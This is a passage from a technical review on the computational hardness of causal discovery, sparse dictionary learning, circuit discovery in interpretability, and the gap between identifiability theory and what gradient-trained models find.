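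Identifiability is a separate requirement from the ladder. An engineer may have an intervention that reliably changes refusals and still not know whether it changed the model's estimate of harm or its tone. The theorems for sparse shift autoencoders and causal differentiating concepts state when the coordinate is unique, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can check directly when the true concepts are unknown.

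### Language models and agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that process text or images. Lamsiyah and colleagues restrict their survey to language. Nelson and colleagues studied a language model and a vision model, while Joshi and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues studied language models. Bal used a toy network and GPT-2. None of these experiments looked for concepts inside an agent acting in an environment. Richens and colleagues did use agents in their 20-state experiment, but they recovered transition probabilities from the agents' choices and did not examine their activations.

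Board games come closer, as with the chess concepts in AlphaZero. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Its activations contain a linear representation of the board, and when the researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that could never occur in a game. This intervention is evidence that the network uses the representation. But the researchers chose the squares and pieces as the concepts to look for, and the network was not trained to win.

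An acting agent is harder to study in one respect, because editing a feature changes its next action and therefore what it sees. Its later activations soon reflect both the edit and the new situation. But sparse shift autoencoders don't require text, and a simulator can easily produce the paired inputs they need, for example by rendering the same scene twice with only the ball moved.

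## What the computational hardness of causal discovery implies

A sparsity prior makes a learner prefer the graph with the fewest arrows that fits the data, but the learner still has to find that graph. Ten objects and one steering command allow $2^{110}$ graphs, which is too many to try one by one, but a cleverer method might not have to try them all. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

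### Finding the smallest network

Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) proved in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that one version of the search is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A variable with $r$ possible values and $q$ combinations of parent values needs $(r-1)q$ parameters. The NP-hard problem is to decide whether any network with at most $d$ parameters can represent a given distribution exactly.

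The theorem assumes that the learner knows the distribution perfectly, so more data would not help. The problem stays NP-hard even if the learner also has an independence oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether two variables are independent given any set of others. It also stays NP-hard if each variable can have at most $k$ parents, for any $k \geq 3$.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, called feedback arc set: remove as few arrows as possible from a directed graph so that no cycles remain. Chickering and colleagues translate any such graph into a distribution:

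1. Each arrow from $V_i$ to $V_j$ becomes a component with seven observed variables and one hidden variable, $H$. The hidden variable affects two of the seven, $C$ and $F$.
2. Because nobody observes $H$, the variables $C$ and $F$ stay dependent whatever else the learner holds fixed. A network without $H$ therefore needs an arrow between them.
3. If the arrow runs from $C$ to $F$, the tables for these two variables need 16 parameters, and the component contains a directed path from $V_i$ to $V_j$. If it runs from $F$ to $C$, they need 18, and there is no such path.
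4. The smallest network uses the cheaper direction wherever it can. But a Bayesian network has no cycles, so every cycle in the original graph needs at least one component with the more expensive direction. The components that cost 18 mark the smallest set of arrows to remove.

For three points in a ring, choosing the direction that needs fewer parameters for each pair would take 48 parameters for these pairs but create a cycle, so the smallest valid network uses 50. One ring is easy to solve, but with thousands of overlapping rings, each choice of direction affects many others.

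This proof depends on the hidden variables. If the learner could observe every $H$, one graph would match all the independences in the data, and the conflict would disappear. Chickering and colleagues point out that when such a graph exists over the observed variables, and each variable has at most $k$ parents, a learner can find it with a polynomial number of independence tests. They doubt that this condition holds in most real-world problems.

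### Allowing hidden causes in the answer

*Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) does not contradict this result, because it solves a different problem. Its graphs may contain a double-headed arrow, $C \leftrightarrow F$, which can represent a hidden common cause. If this arrow is allowed, each component in the proof above needs only 12 parameters for $C$ and $F$ and creates no path. Every component then takes the same form, so the solution contains no information about which arrows to remove from the original graph.

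They also assume faithfulness, so no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel. Each variable has at most $k$ neighbours in the graph. The output leaves the end of an arrow unmarked wherever independence tests can't determine which mark belongs there.

The algorithm from Claassen and colleagues builds on an older one, PC, which starts with a link between every pair of variables. PC removes a link when the two variables are independent given some set of their neighbours. For $N$ variables, there are about $N^2$ pairs and $N^k$ sets of up to $k$ neighbours to try, so PC needs on the order of $N^{k+2}$ tests. Hidden common causes complicate this, because separating two variables may require holding fixed a third that is a neighbour of neither. An earlier extension of PC could search all $2^N$ sets to find such variables. Claassen and colleagues prove that these variables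 always appear in the sets that separate other pairs. Their algorithm therefore only has to combine up to $k$ neighbours of one variable with up to $k$ of the other. This gives $N^{2k}$ combinations for each of $N^2$ links, with up to $N^2$ repeats, for a total on the order of $N^{2(k+2)}$ tests.

With $k=3$ and constants left out, the bounds are:

| Variables | Tests without hidden common causes | Tests with them | Time for the latter at a million tests per second |
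|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^5$ | $10^{10}$ | Nearly 3 hours |
| 100 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ | About 3 million years |

So a problem with a polynomial bound can still be infeasible, and Claassen and colleagues call their own bound "still unfeasible for large N". But the bound is very loose. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with $2^8$ possible sets of other variables, so only 11,520 different tests exist. Claassen and colleagues report that the algorithm typically tries about $2^{2k}$ combinations for a link instead of $N^{2k}$. For 100 variables and $k = 3$, that is 64 combinations instead of $10^{12}$.

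*Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) removes the limit on neighbours. Its algorithm needs on the order of $n^5$ tests for $n$ variables, however dense the graph, if there are no hidden common causes and the available data determine every arrow. Otherwise it recovers a coarser graph whose nodes may be groups of variables. Perfect interventions can supply the missing information, and about $\log_2 n$ of them are enough, or seven for 100 variables. One way to choose them is to number the variables in binary and have each intervention target the variables with a 1 in a particular digit. Any two variables differ in some digit, so some intervention targets one and not the other.

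Claassen and colleagues treat sparsity as a known limit that shortens the search, while Chickering and colleagues study the problem of finding the smallest network, which is closer to what a sparsity prior does.

### Which kinds of sparsity help

Many practical methods score every possible set of parents for each variable, then look for the acyclic graph with the highest total score. *Learning Bayesian Networks Under Sparsity Constraints* (Grüttemeier and Komusiewicz, 2020) examines which restrictions on the graph make this search easier. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Structure Learning* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2012) instead restricts the links that the learner considers. The table combines their results with earlier ones they cite.

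| Restriction | Difficulty of finding the best graph |
|---|---|
| None | NP-hard; about $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables |
| At most $k$ arrows in total | A polynomial multiplied by $2^{O(k)}$ |
| Every arrow touches one of $k$ hub variables | Polynomial for fixed $k$, but the power grows with $k$ |
| At most one parent per variable | Polynomial |
| At most two neighbours per variable | NP-hard |
| Separate groups of at most three variables | NP-hard |
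| At most four candidate neighbours per variable | NP-hard |
| Candidate links form a nearly tree-like network | Polynomial; linear if each variable also has few candidate neighbours |

Causal discovery remains hard even when each variable has few arrows, the kind of sparsity one would expect in a large scene. Limiting the total number of arrows helps only when that total is small. If each of 100 objects has two causes, there are 200 arrows, and an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of arrows is too slow to use.

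Claassen and colleagues can use a limit on how many neighbours each variable has because faithfulness lets them decide whether each link exists with separate tests. In the table's problems, the scores can be arbitrary, so the best parents for one variable may depend on the parents chosen for all the others. A tighter restriction can even make the search harder. Finding the best tree of arrows takes polynomial time, but finding the best single path, which is a special kind of tree, is NP-hard.

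The running time also depends on what the learner counts. Grüttemeier and Komusiewicz show that a running time like the one in the table's second row is unlikely if the limit of $k$ applies to a graph that also links any two parents of the same child. Under faithfulness, that graph is the Markov network, whose links Zhang and colleagues minimise in their method for multiple distributions.

### Time order makes the search easier for agents

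In the feedback arc proof, the choices depend on one another because cycles are banned. Chickering and colleagues note that a known ordering of the variables can remove the difficulty. With such an ordering, a polynomial number of score evaluations is enough if the data perfectly match some graph, possibly one with unobserved variables.

An agent's recordings provide such an ordering, because causes precede effects. If no variable affects another within a time step, no choice of arrows can create a cycle, and the learner can choose the causes of each variable separately. With ten objects and one steering command, each object has 11 possible causes, so there are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, possible sets of causes per object. The learner compares 20,480 sets in total, instead of $2^{110}$ graphs.

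Faithfulness makes the problem even easier if the last frame and command contain all the relevant causes. For each possible arrow, the learner can then test whether the earlier variable helps predict the later one, given all the other earlier variables and the command. That takes 110 tests for ten objects and 10,100 for a hundred.

Each test must hold many variables fixed at once, which can require a lot of data. A hidden cause can also mislead the learner. If a draught pushes two balls for several frames, one ball's movement will help predict the other's, although neither affects the other. And if the camera is slow enough for effects to occur between frames, the learner again has to order variables within a time step. But when an agent can observe the relevant variables often enough, the NP-hardness of causal discovery is not a serious obstacle.

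### When the variables are unknown

All of these theorems take the variables as given. An independence oracle answers questions about the robot and the ball, but a learner that sees only pixels must first choose its variables. Each choice has its own causal graph, and there are infinitely many choices. The theorems don't measure how hard this search is.

Results on sparse dictionary learning, the problem that sparse autoencoders try to solve, are more closely related. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is NP-hard, even when the dictionary has only as many directions as the data have dimensions. The proof uses matrix sparsification, the problem of finding, for a given matrix $M$, an invertible matrix $B$ such that $BM$ has as few non-zero entries as possible.

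Mechanism sparsity leads to a problem similar to matrix sparsification. A learner that has recovered the variables up to linear remixing must find a matrix that puts as many zeros as possible into the table of action effects, $\hat H = Dv^\top H$. The learner must also keep the noise terms independent. Matrix sparsification doesn't have this constraint, so its hardness proof doesn't directly apply.

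Sufficient influence, the assumption that excludes cancelling effects, can make this last step easy. Suppose each of three actions moves a different pair of three variables. Under sufficient influence, the columns of $\hat H$ for each action, collected over many past states, fill a plane. Any two of these planes meet in a line, and each line corresponds to one variable. The learner can find the lines with ordinary linear algebra, without searching through graphs. The earlier step, getting from pixels to a linear remixing, remains difficult because it requires training a neural network with no guarantee of success.

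Dictionary learning is computationally hard even when the dictionary has only two directions and each data point can use at most one of them. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm for this case can always get within $\epsilon$ of the smallest reconstruction error in time polynomial in the size of the data and $1/\epsilon$.

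That theorem covers every possible data set, including those not generated from a true dictionary. Recovery looks more feasible when a true sparse dictionary did generate the data. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves that an autoencoder's expected gradient is very small near the true dictionary when the code is large enough, and its experiments suggest that a local minimum lies nearby. This does not show that training from a random start will end up near the true dictionary, but it is consistent with the contrast that Nelson and colleagues found between artificial data and a language model's activations.

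### Circuits and minimal explanations

Another way to explain a trained network is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce some behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how inherently hard this task is. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported proofs that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even when many practical obstacles are removed, and that approximation does not avoid this hardness.

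The difficulty depends on how small the circuit has to be. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of the components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component 1 computes $x_2$, components 2 and 3 both compute $x_1$, components 4 and 5 both compute the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and component 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

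| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example | Checks needed for a network with $G$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | About $\log G$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | About $G^2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 | – |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 | – |

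Adolfi and colleagues introduced the weakest type, the quasi-minimal circuit, and a binary search that finds one. For 10,000 components, the search takes about 14 checks, compared with up to 100 million for a locally minimal circuit. But a quasi-minimal circuit can contain many irrelevant components, as the first row shows. In the last two rows, component 1 reads $x_2$ directly, while components 2 and 4 reach the same answer by combining $x_1$ with something that cancels it. Both circuits are correct and neither contains the other, but a person would find component 1 much easier to understand.

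*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained to compute two-input logic gates. Even in these networks, the number of candidate circuits grew so fast that the search covered only those that left out more than 30% of the network. The number of possible interpretations of a circuit grew exponentially with its size.

A single check can also be computationally hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that deciding whether a chosen set of inputs always determines a neural network's answer is coNP-complete. One counterexample quickly refutes the claim, but nobody knows an efficient general method for confirming that no counterexample exists. For one type of decision diagram, the same question can be answered in polynomial time.

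*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that when a compact circuit defines the decision rule, confirming that a single input variable is unnecessary is also coNP-complete. Testing on a sample can miss necessary variables. Simas's digit classifier reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary to reproduce them on all $4^{16}$ possible combinations of block values, more than four billion. Simas could show that 15 were necessary without checking every combination because the classifier is a decision tree and its leaves can be compared instead, but an ordinary neural network lacks this structure.

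### From hardness to pessimism

Causal discovery is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a practical learner finding human variables in a complicated world. To prove hardness, Chickering and colleagues had to build distributions with a hidden cause for every arrow and carefully chosen table sizes. There is no particular reason to expect a room with a robot and a ball to resemble these distributions, though nobody has proved that causal discovery is easy in natural scenes. Chickering and colleagues also note that efficient algorithms can work well even when the assumptions behind them fail, and Claassen and colleagues cite exact solvers that handle 30 to 60 variables if the graph is sparse enough.

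A learner may also succeed without being guaranteed to find the sparsest graph. Lachapelle and colleagues learned on/off switches by gradient descent instead of searching through graphs, which worked well on simulated data that met their assumptions. However, a graph with nearly the minimum size may be quite different from the correct one. In the feedback arc proof, reversing an arrow adds two parameters, and in the example of the robot and ball on a spring, the graphs for the real objects and the blends differ by a single arrow. Relaxed penalties are therefore safest when the wrong models need many more arrows than the right one.

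The hardness argument is weakest for agents that are already trained. An engineer can read the wiring between the units from the network's code, so no one has to discover the causal graph among them. The engineer can also set any activation. If the concept already has a name, such as the ball's position, finding a direction that predicts it is an ordinary regression problem, which a computer solves quickly.

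*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that specifying an algorithm in advance makes it feasible to search for its circuit in large language models, but this search cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified. The hardness results therefore matter most when an engineer wants to find concepts that have no names or to prove that an explanation is complete.

### What training actually finds

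A better argument for pessimism than NP-hardness is that identifiability theorems apply only to models at the global optimum of the training objective, which gradient descent may not reach.

Even in linear ICA, there is a gap between what the data determine and what an efficient algorithm can find. In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) prove that about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to recover $d$ mixed signals with error $\varepsilon$ if computing time is unlimited. For a large class of efficient algorithms, the number of samples must also be at least about $d^2$. With 1,000 signals and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means a million samples instead of 100,000. If starting points are chosen at random, the number of attempts needed to find a useful one grows exponentially with $d$. Auddy and Yuan avoid this with a better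 way to choose the starting point, which works once there are about $d^2$ samples, so the problem remains manageable with more data.

Nonlinear mixing is less well understood. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studies methods that use an auxiliary variable and derives the sample size

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta}\right).$$

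Here $\epsilon$ is 1 minus the MCC, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\Delta$ measures how much the auxiliary variable changes the distribution of the latent variables. The symbol $\Theta$ means this number is sufficient and necessary, up to a constant factor. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of variables takes about twice as much.

The bound assumes that training finds the global optimum. A second version covers gradient descent, but assumes that the training objective has no poor solutions where training can get stuck. In Jiang's own experiments, the error should have shrunk in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, but even in the best training configuration it shrank in proportion to $n^{-0.0014}$, which is practically no improvement.

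The experiments are also hard to reconcile with each other. One suggests that 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten variables and $\Delta=1$, but another used the same values and had errors between 0.53 and 0.65.

Jiang attributes the gap to gradient descent missing the global optimum, but two of the results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Longer training should bring a network closer to the optimum, yet the error rose from 0.53 after 1,000 steps to 0.65 after 20,000. Jiang also started some networks near the true solution. Their error fell from 0.58 with 500 samples to 0.51 with 10,000, whereas the predicted rate would have reduced it to about 0.13. These networks may have ended up far from the true solution because, on finite data, other variables score better on the training objective. Similarly, a network that Buchholz and Schölkopf started at the correct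 solution moved to a simpler one. A better optimiser would not help in such cases, because the objective itself leads to the wrong variables.
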